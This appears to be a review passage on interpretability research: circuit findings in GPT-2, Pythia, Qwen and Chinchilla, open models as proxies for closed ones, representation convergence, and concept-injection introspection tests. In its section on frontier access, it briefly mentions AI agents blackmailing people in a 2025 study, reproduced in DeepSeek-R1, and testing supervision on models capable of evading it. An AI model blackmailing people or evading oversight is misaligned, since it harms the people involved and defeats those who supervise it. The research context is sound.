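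The best-supported claim is that, on short prompts with two names, GPT-2 small uses the position of the repeated name to choose between them, and that attention in layers 7 and 8 carries this signal to the last token. Patching whole heads, following gradients from the name movers' attention, and searching for a direction all support this claim. Makelov and colleagues also tested their directions on names and a template not used in the search. The best single direction still failed to reverse about a quarter of the answers.

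Which heads carry the signal is less certain. Wu and colleagues confirmed that heads 8.6 and 8.10 matter most in layer 8, but a single direction across those two heads reversed less than 20% of answers, and they needed nearly all the layer's heads for the full effect. There is good evidence that the name movers copy the answer in normal operation, but not that the model needs them to do so, since ablating them causes a 5% drop.

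Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict which new prompts would cause errors. If GPT-2 finds the answer by avoiding a repeated name, it should make more errors when the other name is repeated too. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the wrong name got the higher logit 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second Mary, which the original analysis does not cover, so the circuit predicted the direction of the change but not its size.

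The circuit's measured faithfulness depends on the ablation, the templates and the order of averaging, so no single percentage describes GPT-2 itself. The 26 heads are not a unique or complete account of how the model does even this task, and separate evidence is needed to determine whether other models have the same circuit.

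## The same circuits across model sizes, seeds and architectures

The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small comes from one training run of one model. Another seed, a larger model or a different attention design might have produced another mechanism. On simple tasks, models of different sizes generally seem to implement the same algorithm with the same kinds of attention head, but the specific heads and their number vary. Most of this evidence comes from one model family, Pythia.

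### Induction heads

The best-known mechanism to reappear across models is the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If a passage contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, an induction head raises the score of "Curie" as the next token. This takes two heads in different layers. A previous-token head first copies information about each token to the token after it, so the vector for "Curie" also indicates that "Marie" came before. At the second "Marie", the induction head uses that information to attend to "Curie" and copies it to the output. Researchers at Anthropic first described induction heads in two-layer attention-only models, and one-layer models did not have them.

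Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then followed 34 transformers through training. They defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence, and its output must raise that token's score. The tokens are random so that the model can't predict them from which words usually go together.

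In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, just as the models became much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text. The researchers measured this ability as the loss (prediction error) at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. When they changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too.

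They suggested that induction heads account for most in-context learning, and rated their own evidence:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

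The evidence is weaker for large models because the researchers relied mainly on timing, observing that the heads formed when in-context learning improved, whereas in small models they could also ablate the heads and found that in-context learning got worse. Another mechanism that formed at the same time would produce the same pattern. It is therefore well established that models of many sizes have induction heads, but much less certain how much these heads contribute to in-context learning in large models.

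### One task in several sizes of Pythia

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at 154 checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of training. Their four tasks were the indirect object task studied in GPT-2, choosing "he" or "she" for a name, matching a verb to its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

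At each checkpoint they scored the model's connections with EAP-IG, the gradient method described earlier, and kept the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 80% of the model's performance. For the indirect object task they also used path patching to check the steps known from GPT-2. They started with the name movers and copy-suppression heads at the output and worked back to the S-inhibition heads, then to the induction and duplicate-token heads.

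For each step, they calculated what share of the total effect came from heads with the expected role. The share was above 70% at the output and generally above 50% at the other steps. These shares stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed, in every model from 160 million parameters up. The 70-million model never learned the task. At a share of 50%, half the effect comes from heads that fit none of the known roles, so the algorithm describes the main way these models do the task but not everything they do.

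Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost that role late in training while a head six layers later took it over. Task performance hardly changed. A list of head numbers for one checkpoint could therefore be out of date at the next, even though the account of the algorithm still held.

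The kinds of head also varied a little. Pythia-160M's circuit had no duplicate-token heads, but the larger models' circuits did. Copy-suppression heads helped in Pythia by lowering the score of the repeated name, whereas in GPT-2 small they mostly lowered the score of the correct name.

Larger models also had larger circuits, with more heads sharing each role. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks. Pythia comes in only six sizes between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and with six points a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 0.05 level. Only the correlation for the task with years was that high.

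The Pythia models were all trained on the same data, which may be part of why the circuits formed at similar times in models of different sizes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the results hold outside the Pythia family.

### Five ways for two circuits to match

Whether two models have "the same" circuit depends on what has to match. The number of a head within its layer is arbitrary, so nobody should expect head 4.6 to do the same job in two models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five kinds of correspondence, and tested two of them:

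| Correspondence | What matches between models | Result in Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job the components do | Not tested |
| Developmental | When they appear in training | Strong |
| Positional | Their layer, or their relative depth | Weak |
| Relational | How they interact with other components | Not tested |
| Configurational | Their region or shape in the space of weights or activations | Not tested |

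His test used previous-token heads, which he calls 1-back heads. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, he measured how much attention head $h$ pays on average to the token just before the current one:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

He ran 36 models on a laptop, nine seeds each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, and took the highest value in each model at 16 checkpoints.

Strong previous-token attention appeared in nearly all of the models between about 512 and 2,000 training steps, or roughly 1 to 4 billion tokens. This narrow range is better evidence of similarity than the correlations between the models' attention curves, which averaged 0.99 for two seeds of one size and 0.95 for two different sizes. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps, and any two curves that start near zero and rise at about the same time will correlate strongly.

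The layer where these heads formed varied much more. In Pythia-14M, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. There was little agreement between model sizes beyond a weak peak in the middle layers. Larger models consistently developed these heads earlier, faster and more strongly.

Trott measured where the heads attend but not what they do to the output. The study therefore doesn't establish functional correspondence, which he considers the minimum for calling two circuits the same. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found similar timing in Pythia-14M and 410M for a less basic kind of head that may help the model work out which meaning of an ambiguous word applies.

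### Retraining one model fifty times

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) asked whether two teams training the same architecture on the same data would get the same attention heads. They trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style models, with 50 seeds each for models of two, four and eight layers and five for models the size of GPT-2 small.

To compare heads, they gave two models the same prompts and treated each head's attention pattern as one long vector. The stability of head $i$ in model $m$ is its similarity to the best match in the same layer of another model, averaged over the $N-1$ other models:

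$$S_i^{(m)} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\ne m}\;\max_j\;\operatorname*{mean}_{p}\;\cos\bigl(A_i^m(p),\,A_j^n(p)\bigr)$$

In an eight-layer model, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps the weights from growing too large, made heads considerably more stable. The residual stream varied less than the heads did. In the later layers, unstable heads tended to be more important than their neighbours. This is a problem for circuit research, because the heads most worth explaining in those layers may not reappear in another training run.

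A stability of 0.70 doesn't mean that the heads are 70% the same, because even heads that do quite different things can score well above zero. Suppose one head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far and another attends only to the previous token. The cosine similarity between their patterns is 0.68 on a 5-token prompt, 0.54 on a 10-token prompt and 0.30 on a 50-token prompt. Bali and colleagues found that stability dropped sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and some of that drop may come from the measure. The comparison between layers is safer, since every layer received the same prompts.

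### One model is one observation

A short calculation shows how little extra prompts help when an experiment covers only one model. Suppose a mechanism has an effect of varying strength in different models, and the experimenter wants its average. With $M$ models and $n$ prompts for each, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{models}}^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{prompts}}^2}{Mn}$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 between models and 2 between prompts. Testing one model on 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of 0.504, and using a million prompts reduces it only to 0.500. Testing ten models on 100 prompts each takes the same 1,000 runs as the first experiment and gives a standard error of 0.17.

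The same limit applies to a yes-or-no finding. Suppose an experimenter finds a mechanism in 3 of 3 models. The exact two-sided 95% interval for the share of all models that have it runs from $p$ to 100%, where

$$p^3 = 0.025, \qquad p \approx 0.29$$

If only 29% of models had the mechanism, three models picked at random would all have it about 2.5% of the time. Finding it in three out of three models is therefore compatible with most models lacking it. With 29% as the lower bound for three out of three, the same calculation gives 54% for six out of six, and it takes 36 out of 36 to reach 90%.

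Trott's 36 models came in four sizes from one family and were trained on the same data, but the calculation assumes independent draws from the population that the claim is about. If the correlation between models in a group is $\rho$, then $M$ of them carry about as much information as $M/(1+(M-1)\rho)$ independent ones. For example, nine seeds with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent models.

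The number of observations depends on the claim. The 50 seeds of an eight-layer model are 50 observations for a claim about that model and its training recipe, but only one for a claim about language models in general. As Trott points out, there is also no random sample of language models, because companies and laboratories build the ones that suit their purposes. The interval therefore understates the uncertainty, even for models from three unrelated families.

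Trott argues that even if automated methods soon made it easy to find the circuit in any new model, researchers would still need a way to describe how circuits in different models resemble each other and differ. This is a reply to the objection that such methods will remove the need to generalise.

### Two attention designs, six models

Larger models often differ from older small ones in design as well as size. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads keep separate queries but share one set of keys and values. If a layer has $h$ query heads and $n_{kv}$ key-value heads, each key-value head serves $r = h/n_{kv}$ query heads, and query head $i$ computes

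$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r\rfloor}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)V_{\lfloor i/r\rfloor}$$

With $r=1$ this is ordinary multi-head attention. Developers use grouping to save memory, because a model generating text has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that this choice affects circuits more than size does. He compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. He tested them on the indirect object task, repeated random sequences and simple facts, such as the capital of France. For each task he ablated heads one after another and counted how many it took to do 80% of the possible damage:

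| Model | Attention | Indirect object | Repeated sequences | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Multi-head | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Multi-head | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Multi-head | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Grouped-query | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Grouped-query | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grouped-query | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The counts for facts cover only those that every model in the family knew. On all three tasks, every Qwen2.5 model needed fewer ablations than every Pythia model.

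But these six models can't show that attention design is the reason. Every model with multi-head attention is a Pythia and every model with grouped-query attention is a Qwen2.5, so any other difference between the families could explain the table equally well. Venkatesh lists the training data, the tokeniser and the training recipe. The prompts for facts also differed, since Qwen2.5 received questions and Pythia received sentences to complete. Adding more sizes of Pythia and Qwen2.5 would not separate attention design from these other differences. Venkatesh suggests training matched models with and without grouped-query attention. Testing several unrelated families of each design would take less compute but would be a weaker check.

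The counts are also hard to compare because ablating one key-value head disrupts every query head that shares it, six in Qwen2.5-1.5B and seven in the other two. Venkatesh treats this sharing as the cause of the concentration, but it also changes the unit of measurement. Counted in query heads, one ablation on the indirect object task disables six heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while ablating two is enough in Pythia-1.4B. On repeated sequences, six ablations could disable up to 36 query heads, compared with 22 in Pythia-1.4B. Only the difference for facts clearly remains after this conversion.

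Another problem is that the most important head for both names and facts in the two larger Qwen2.5 models is in layer 0. Every later layer depends on this one, so damage there may simply leave the model unable to process text. The control ablations were in other layers, so they show that layer 0 is unusual but not that the damage is specific to these tasks. Measuring the same ablation's effect on ordinary prose would help to settle this.

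Comparing models within one family avoids the confound with attention design, and size made a difference within the Qwen2.5 family. The most important head for the indirect object task was in layer 23, the last layer, in the 0.5-billion model, but in layer 0 in the 1.5-billion and 7-billion models. Ablating all the attention in layer 0 cut accuracy on facts by 36% in the smallest model, 97% in the middle one and 93% in the largest. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition, but only one model is below the supposed threshold, and its training run could be unusual. For that model, he also reports eight ablations for facts in the text but one in the table.

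### Up to 70 billion parameters

In the largest of these studies, the smaller models couldn't do the task, so they had no circuit to compare. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a closed Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters chose the right letter 25% and 26% of the time, about what guessing would give, while the largest reached 68%. The 7-billion model scored 32% when the researchers tested it on the text of the answer instead, so it had some of the knowledge but couldn't turn it into a letter. The researchers think this ability appeared late because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is hard to learn.

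The methods used on GPT-2 still worked at this size. Together, 32 of the more than 5,000 heads and 13 of the 80 MLPs supplied 80% of the positive direct effect on the right letter. Patching all 45 components from a question with a different answer moved most of the model's performance to the new answer.

Explaining what the heads represent was harder. Some of them attend from the last token to the correct letter, and on ordinary questions they still did so when their queries and keys were reduced to three dimensions. Those dimensions seemed to encode an item's place in a list. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that the explanation is partial. Their study is good evidence that a well-resourced team can locate components in a 70-billion-parameter model,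 but they didn't test whether the model contains any circuit found in a smaller one.

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to predict which components of a larger model matter from those that matter in a smaller one. They trained a matrix to convert importance scores for the 528 heads and MLPs of a Llama-3 model with 1 billion parameters into scores for the 700 in one with 3 billion. They used five tasks for training and a sixth for testing. On a measure that averages faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, the predicted circuits had a mean score of 0.44, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model and 0.25 for circuits predicted with a random matrix.

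The matrix might have learned which components of the larger model are important regardless of the task, without using the smaller model's circuit. When the researchers scrambled the smaller model's scores to check this, the average fell to about 0.30, so the smaller model's circuit does seem to carry useful information overall. On the indirect object task, however, the prediction scored 0.31, barely above the 0.28 for the scrambled version. Transfer was also weaker across larger gaps in size, and much weaker in Qwen2.5.

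Comparing one small model with one large model from another family shows much less. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a one-person study, used sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 9B. Texts on the same topic clustered together in every layer tested in GPT-2, but only in the final layer in Gemma. The difference could come from model size, training data, architecture or the autoencoders, which activated about 7% to 38% of their latents on a text in Gemma and about 1% in GPT-2.

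Models that share simple mechanisms may still differ in more complicated ones. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares three models of about 1 billion parameters with different architectures. Induction and previous-token heads formed in all three within the first 2% of training, but the circuits for tasks that combine simpler operations differed between architectures. Tigges and colleagues had warned that this could happen, because their four tasks were easy enough for small models, and a harder task may have more than one workable algorithm.

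## Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Outsiders can't look for circuits in a closed model, although some developers return the probabilities of a few likely tokens along with the text. Researchers who study an open model in its place usually assume that their findings carry over to the closed one. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested part of that assumption by removing sentences from prompts and comparing how the answers of eleven models changed. For a typical pair of models, the changes in one model's answers accounted for a little under half of the variation in the other's.

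### Reading one direction through an interface

Suppose a model has to answer "true" or "false". Let $z$ be its final hidden state at the last token, after the last rescaling step. The score of token $t$ is the product of $z$ and a stored vector $u_t$, so its log-probability is

$$\log P(t) = z\cdot u_t - C, \qquad C = \log\sum_s \exp(z\cdot u_s)$$

Calculating $C$ takes the scores of the whole vocabulary, which no commercial interface returns. But $C$ is the same for every token, so it cancels when the experimenter subtracts one log-probability from another:

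$$\ell = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false}) = z\cdot(u_{\text{true}}-u_{\text{false}}) = z\cdot v$$

This number is the log-odds, the same quantity as the logit difference in the GPT-2 experiments. If the interface gives "true" a probability of 90% and "false" 5%, the log-odds are $\ln 18$, or about 2.9. The outsider still doesn't know $z$ or $v$, only their product, which is the position of the hidden state along one direction multiplied by the length of $v$.

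Chlenski and colleagues then remove sentence $i$ from the prompt $x$ and measure the change:

$$\Delta\ell_i = \ell(x)-\ell(x_{\setminus i}) = \Delta z\cdot v = \lVert\Delta z\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\cos(\Delta z, v)$$

They call this the sentence's attribution, which is positive if the sentence pushed the model towards "true". Removing a sentence can move the hidden state a long way and still give an attribution near zero, if the movement is at right angles to $v$. In practice the equalities are approximate, because the researchers sum the probabilities of nine spellings of each label.

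### Four measures of fidelity

Each measure is a squared correlation, $r^2$, between a stand-in model $S$ and a target model $T$:

| Fidelity | Formula | What the experimenter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | $r^2(\ell_S,\ \ell_T)$ | Log-probabilities from both models |
| Attribution | $r^2(\Delta\ell_S,\ \Delta\ell_T)$ | Log-probabilities from both models |
| Mechanistic | $r^2(m_S,\ m_T)$ | Hidden states or attention from both models |
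| Cross-level | $r^2(m_S,\ \Delta\ell_T)$ | Internals of the stand-in, log-probabilities from the target |

Here $m$ is an internal measurement for each sentence. It can be the last token's attention to the sentence, the distance $\lVert\Delta z\rVert$ that the hidden state moves when the sentence is removed, or the cosine between $\Delta z$ and $v$.

Squared correlation ignores differences in scale, which is useful because GPT-4.1's log-odds exceed 30 while those of Llama 3.1 8B stay below 10. The squared correlation would equal 1 if a linear map turned one model's hidden states into the other's and also matched their readout directions. A low value rules out that kind of correspondence but not looser ones.

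### Eleven models, 27,516 sentences

The researchers ran five models on their own graphics card: Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. They used six others through APIs: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, two Llamas with 70 billion parameters, and Llama 4 Maverick. The three large Llamas are open-weight models, but the team lacked the capacity to run them and treated them as closed. So half of the 30 pairs that the paper counts as open-to-closed consist of two open-weight models.

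The experiments used four benchmarks. BoolQ consists of true-or-false questions about Wikipedia passages, and WinoGrande requires choosing between two ways to fill a blank. ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, and RACE is a multiple-choice reading test. Most of the results came from BoolQ, whose 3,270 prompts contain 27,516 removable segments, including the instructions and each question.

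| Comparison on BoolQ | Model pairs | Median $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | All 55 | 0.72 |
| Attributions | All 55 | 0.45 |
| Average attention to each sentence | 10 open pairs | 0.90 |
| Distance the hidden state moves | 10 open pairs | 0.84 |
| Cosine between the movement and $v$ | 10 open pairs | 0.20 |
| One model's attention against another's attributions | Open model to any other | 0.002 |

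An $r^2$ of 0.45 is a correlation of about 0.67, so each sentence's effects are fairly similar across models. Choosing a stand-in from the target's own family helped only slightly, with a median $r^2$ of 0.49 within families and 0.44 across them. For single words instead of sentences, the overall median fell to 0.17.

Qwen 0.5B agreed least with the other models. Its log-odds for true and false questions overlap heavily, so it can barely do the task, yet it attends to mostly the same text as the larger Qwen models. Attending to the same text is therefore weak evidence that two models are doing the same thing.

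Random variation in the hosted models explains almost none of the disagreement. Correcting for run-to-run noise, measured over five runs of every model, raised the median agreement between attributions only from 0.451 to 0.455. To estimate how much agreement would appear if the models ignored what the sentences said, the team shuffled one model's attributions among segments with the same role, position, correct answer and model answers. Agreement fell from 0.45 to 0.18. Nearly all of the remaining agreement came from the question, since deleting it weakens whatever answer a model was going to give. For passage sentences alone, shuffling reduced agreement from 0.40 to 0.02, so nearly all of that agreement depended on what the sentences said.

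The result for attention is near zero partly because attention can't be negative, while an attribution can. A sentence that pushes hard towards "false" may get as much attention as one that pushes towards "true". When the researchers ignored the sign and predicted only the size of the attribution, average attention scored 0.20, or 0.11 on passage sentences after they allowed for length. The distance the hidden state moved scored 0.40 on the same sentences. An open model's internals can therefore give some idea of how much a sentence affects another model's answer. The first version of the paper was more pessimistic about this.

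### Agreement on the right answer

The paper's main conclusion in June 2026 was that models that give the same answer often do so for different reasons. The evidence was the gap between prediction fidelity and attribution fidelity. An analysis in the November 2026 revision undercuts this comparison.

Suppose two models both have average log-odds of 6 on questions whose answer is "true" and −6 on questions whose answer is "false", with a standard deviation of 2 in each group and no correlation between the two models within either group. If the groups are the same size, $r^2$ over all the questions is still 0.81, because both models usually answer correctly. Attributions mostly avoid this problem, because subtracting one log-odds from another cancels the general lean towards "true" or "false".

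Chlenski and colleagues therefore recalculated both measures with the correct answer held fixed:

| BoolQ prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity | Pairs with higher prediction fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 | 55 of 55 |
| Answer is true | 0.50 | 0.43 | 52 of 55 |
| Answer is false | 0.41 | 0.43 | 19 of 55 |
| Answer is true, both models correct | 0.21 | 0.56 | 3 of 55 |
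| Answer is false, both models correct | 0.20 | 0.51 | 2 of 55 |

The gap shrinks for true answers, disappears for false ones, and reverses among questions both models get right. The reversal shouldn't be taken too literally either, because keeping only correct answers of one kind leaves a narrower range of log-odds, which tends to lower a correlation. The researchers conclude that the two measures aren't on a common scale.

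This weakens the claim that agreement on predictions overstates agreement on attributions. It also casts doubt on the claim, in the conference abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity*, that agreement on predictions is necessary but insufficient for carrying mechanistic findings over to a closed model. Among questions that both models answered correctly, attributions agreed moderately well even though the finer differences in log-odds hardly agreed. The finding that attributions agree only moderately still holds, because it doesn't depend on the comparison with predictions. Prediction fidelity over all prompts is also still a good way to choose a stand-in, because it ranked the 55 pairs in nearly the same order as attribution fidelity (a rank correlation of 0.94).

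### When the stand-in works

The revision also looks at which prompts an open model can help with. For each prompt, the researchers found the passage sentence whose removal most weakened Qwen 14B's answer, and called the size of that effect the model's support. On the third of prompts with the highest support, Qwen and GPT-4o relied most on the same sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the other prompts. Chance would give 29%. Picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question gave 63%, so part of the agreement is easy to get without any model.

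Support can be measured without access to the closed model, which makes it a practical screen, and Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't work as a substitute for it. But Qwen answered "true" on more than four fifths of the high-support prompts. A "false" answer often depends on something the passage leaves out, which removing sentences can't reveal.

The stand-in also did badly on the closed models' mistakes. When a hosted model was wrong and Qwen was right, the two models shared a top sentence only 40–49% of the time, even on high-support prompts. This is a serious limitation for safety work, which often tries to explain such failures.

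These results cover only classification, where one number can summarise the answer, and no equally simple measure exists for a page of free text. Removing input segments tests which evidence a model depends on, not which heads or layers process it, so the study leaves open whether a circuit found in one model exists in another. The main measures use only the last layer. When the researchers applied the same readout at every layer of the five open models, attribution fidelity stayed below about 0.08 for the first half of the network and reached 0.40 only at the end. The early values are hard to interpret because a model may not yet be using the direction $v$ there.

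The study omits the Claude and GPT-5 families because their interfaces expose no log-probabilities. The closed models it does include return only the 19 most likely tokens. If a model assigns nearly all the probability to "true", "false" may drop off the list, and the researchers then have to discard that segment. For pairs involving GPT-4.1, this typically removed a quarter of the data, from the prompts on which the models were most confident.

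### The case for convergence

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) give a general reason to expect findings to transfer from open models to closed ones. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they argue that neural networks represent data in increasingly similar ways. They found that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances between data points in their representations become more similar, even though one kind receives images and the other text. They propose that networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they liken to Plato's ideal forms. If they are right, a closed frontier model should represent its inputs much as the best open models do.

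Researchers measure this similarity in several ways. One is to take matched photographs and captions, find the ten nearest neighbours of each photograph in the vision model and of each caption in the language model, and count how many they share. Another is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the pairwise similarities at once. For centred matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input,

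$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\bigl((XX^{\top})^2\bigr)\,\mathrm{tr}\bigl((YY^{\top})^2\bigr)}}$$

If each row holds a single number, this reduces to $r^2$, so prediction fidelity is CKA along one direction.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can score higher on CKA for reasons unrelated to convergence. Wider models can score higher because CKA between two sets of unrelated random vectors is roughly $d/(n+d)$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $d$ is the length of each vector. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for vectors of length 1,024 and 0.8 for vectors of length 4,096. Deeper models can also score higher because studies usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

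To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and texts many times, took the best layer match each time, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. So more capable models are increasingly similar in which inputs they place close together, but the evidence that their overall arrangements of inputs also become more similar mostly disappeared. Gröger and colleagues regard this as refining the hypothesis rather than refuting it, and named the narrower version after Aristotle.

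Two papers criticise their correction. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, which would leave open whether the overall arrangement converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they use near neighbours or the whole dataset.

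Other critics think the hypothesis is too vague to test. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), researchers must first specify which differences between two representations to ignore. If they allow any linear map and have few inputs, nearly any two representations match, for the same reason that a probe can fit random labels on 200 prompts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns against mistaking spurious correlation for representation and calls for more attention to how a system uses its representations in a task. By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence already overwhelming, but accepts that there is no consensus on what the models converge to.

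Untrained networks are a problem here too. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found a CKA of 0.864 between randomly initialised models, but only 0.612 between trained ones. Much of the similarity between language models may therefore come from their shared architecture. In the trained models, similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the answer is determined.

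The best evidence that convergence extends to how models use their representations is an intervention in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026). The paper assigns each word the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, mostly aligns these vectors between language and vision models. Adding a word's rotated vector from a text-only model to part of an image in a vision–language model changed which object the vision–language model reported there. This transfer is somewhat less surprising because vision–language models usually contain a language model, but a correlation between hidden states could not have shown that the vector changes what the model reports.

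These results are compatible with the moderate agreement on attributions. Two models can represent the same passages as similar and still respond differently when a sentence is removed, because the response depends on a small movement along one direction. Convergence makes it more likely that an open model contains the same concepts as a closed one, but it is much weaker evidence that both reach a particular answer in the same way.

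### Does safety research need frontier models?

In a 2023 statement, Anthropic said that a major reason it exists is its belief that safety researchers must work on frontier systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the same year that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

The argument for using frontier models is strongest for behaviour that weaker models can't produce. A method for supervising an untrustworthy model needs to be tested on a model capable of evading it. Deliberative alignment, a technique in which a model reasons about written safety rules before answering, needs a model that reasons well. OpenAI demonstrated it in 2024 on o1, then a frontier model. A similar case in interpretability is Chinchilla's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, which its smaller versions lacked. If dangerous abilities appear as abruptly,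 work on small models could miss them.

Critics reply that most safety problems are already present in models that anyone can download, and that researchers are short of time rather than capable models. They also argue that building stronger models for research creates the risks that the research is supposed to reduce. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* in 2023 that progress in capabilities was far ahead of progress in understanding what happens inside the systems. Researchers still have no complete account of the GPT-2 name circuit, for example.

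The published record mostly favours the critics. A language model with a written rubric scored 477 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025 by how much their main result depended on frontier models:

| Dependence on frontier models | Papers and posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No model needed, or weaker models were enough | 307 | 64% |
| Stronger models helped, but weaker ones also showed the result | 157 | 33% |
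| Frontier model necessary | 13 | 2.7% |

Of 104 interpretability works, 86.5% were in the top row. Even blackmail by AI agents, which Anthropic studied in several frontier models in 2025, appeared in the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, in 79% of the main trials.

The case for frontier access is stronger among the most cited quarter of the papers, where the share that needed a frontier model rises to 7.3% and stronger models helped with nearly half. Frontier companies contributed to 36% of all the papers but 52% of the highly cited ones. That difference could be due to their staff, money and publicity as easily as to their models. The scoring is also rough. In a hand check of ten papers, the human and the model gave the same score to only five, although none of the disagreements involved the frontier-only category. The count excludes unpublished work inside the companies, where research that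 needs frontier models is most likely to be.

A more basic problem is that the count doesn't show whether a result from one model holds on others. A defence that works on Llama 2 7B counts as needing no frontier model, even if nobody has tried it on one. So the 2.7% is good evidence that researchers can invent and test methods on open models, and a pause at the frontier would probably not stop most interpretability research. But the figure does not justify applying a finding about Qwen to Claude. Someone with access to Claude has to check whether the finding holds there. When Anthropic reports something about Claude's internals, as it has with introspection, outsiders can only look for the same effect in open models.

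## The search for Claude's introspection result in open models

On 29 October 2025, Anthropic published *Signs of introspection in large language models*, summarizing experiments by its researcher Jack Lindsey. He had added concepts to the hidden states of Claude models, and two of the models could sometimes report that this had happened and name the concept. Several researchers have since tried the same experiment on open models. One had no successes in 400 trials on Llama 3.1 405B. A second group found a weaker form of the effect in the same model by changing an earlier layer, so the failure was probably due more to the settings than to any limit of Llama.

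### Adding a concept to the hidden states

Lindsey calls the method concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). To get a vector for "bread", he gives the model the request "Tell me about bread." and records the hidden state at one layer, on the last token before the answer. He then subtracts the average hidden state for the same request about 100 other words, which removes whatever the requests have in common:

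$$v_c = h_L(c) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{w} h_L(w)$$

In a new conversation he adds this vector at the same layer, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to every token from just before the question to the end of the answer:

$$h'_{L,t} = h_{L,t} + \alpha\, v_c$$

The model is first told that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so on half of the trials. It is then asked, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?"

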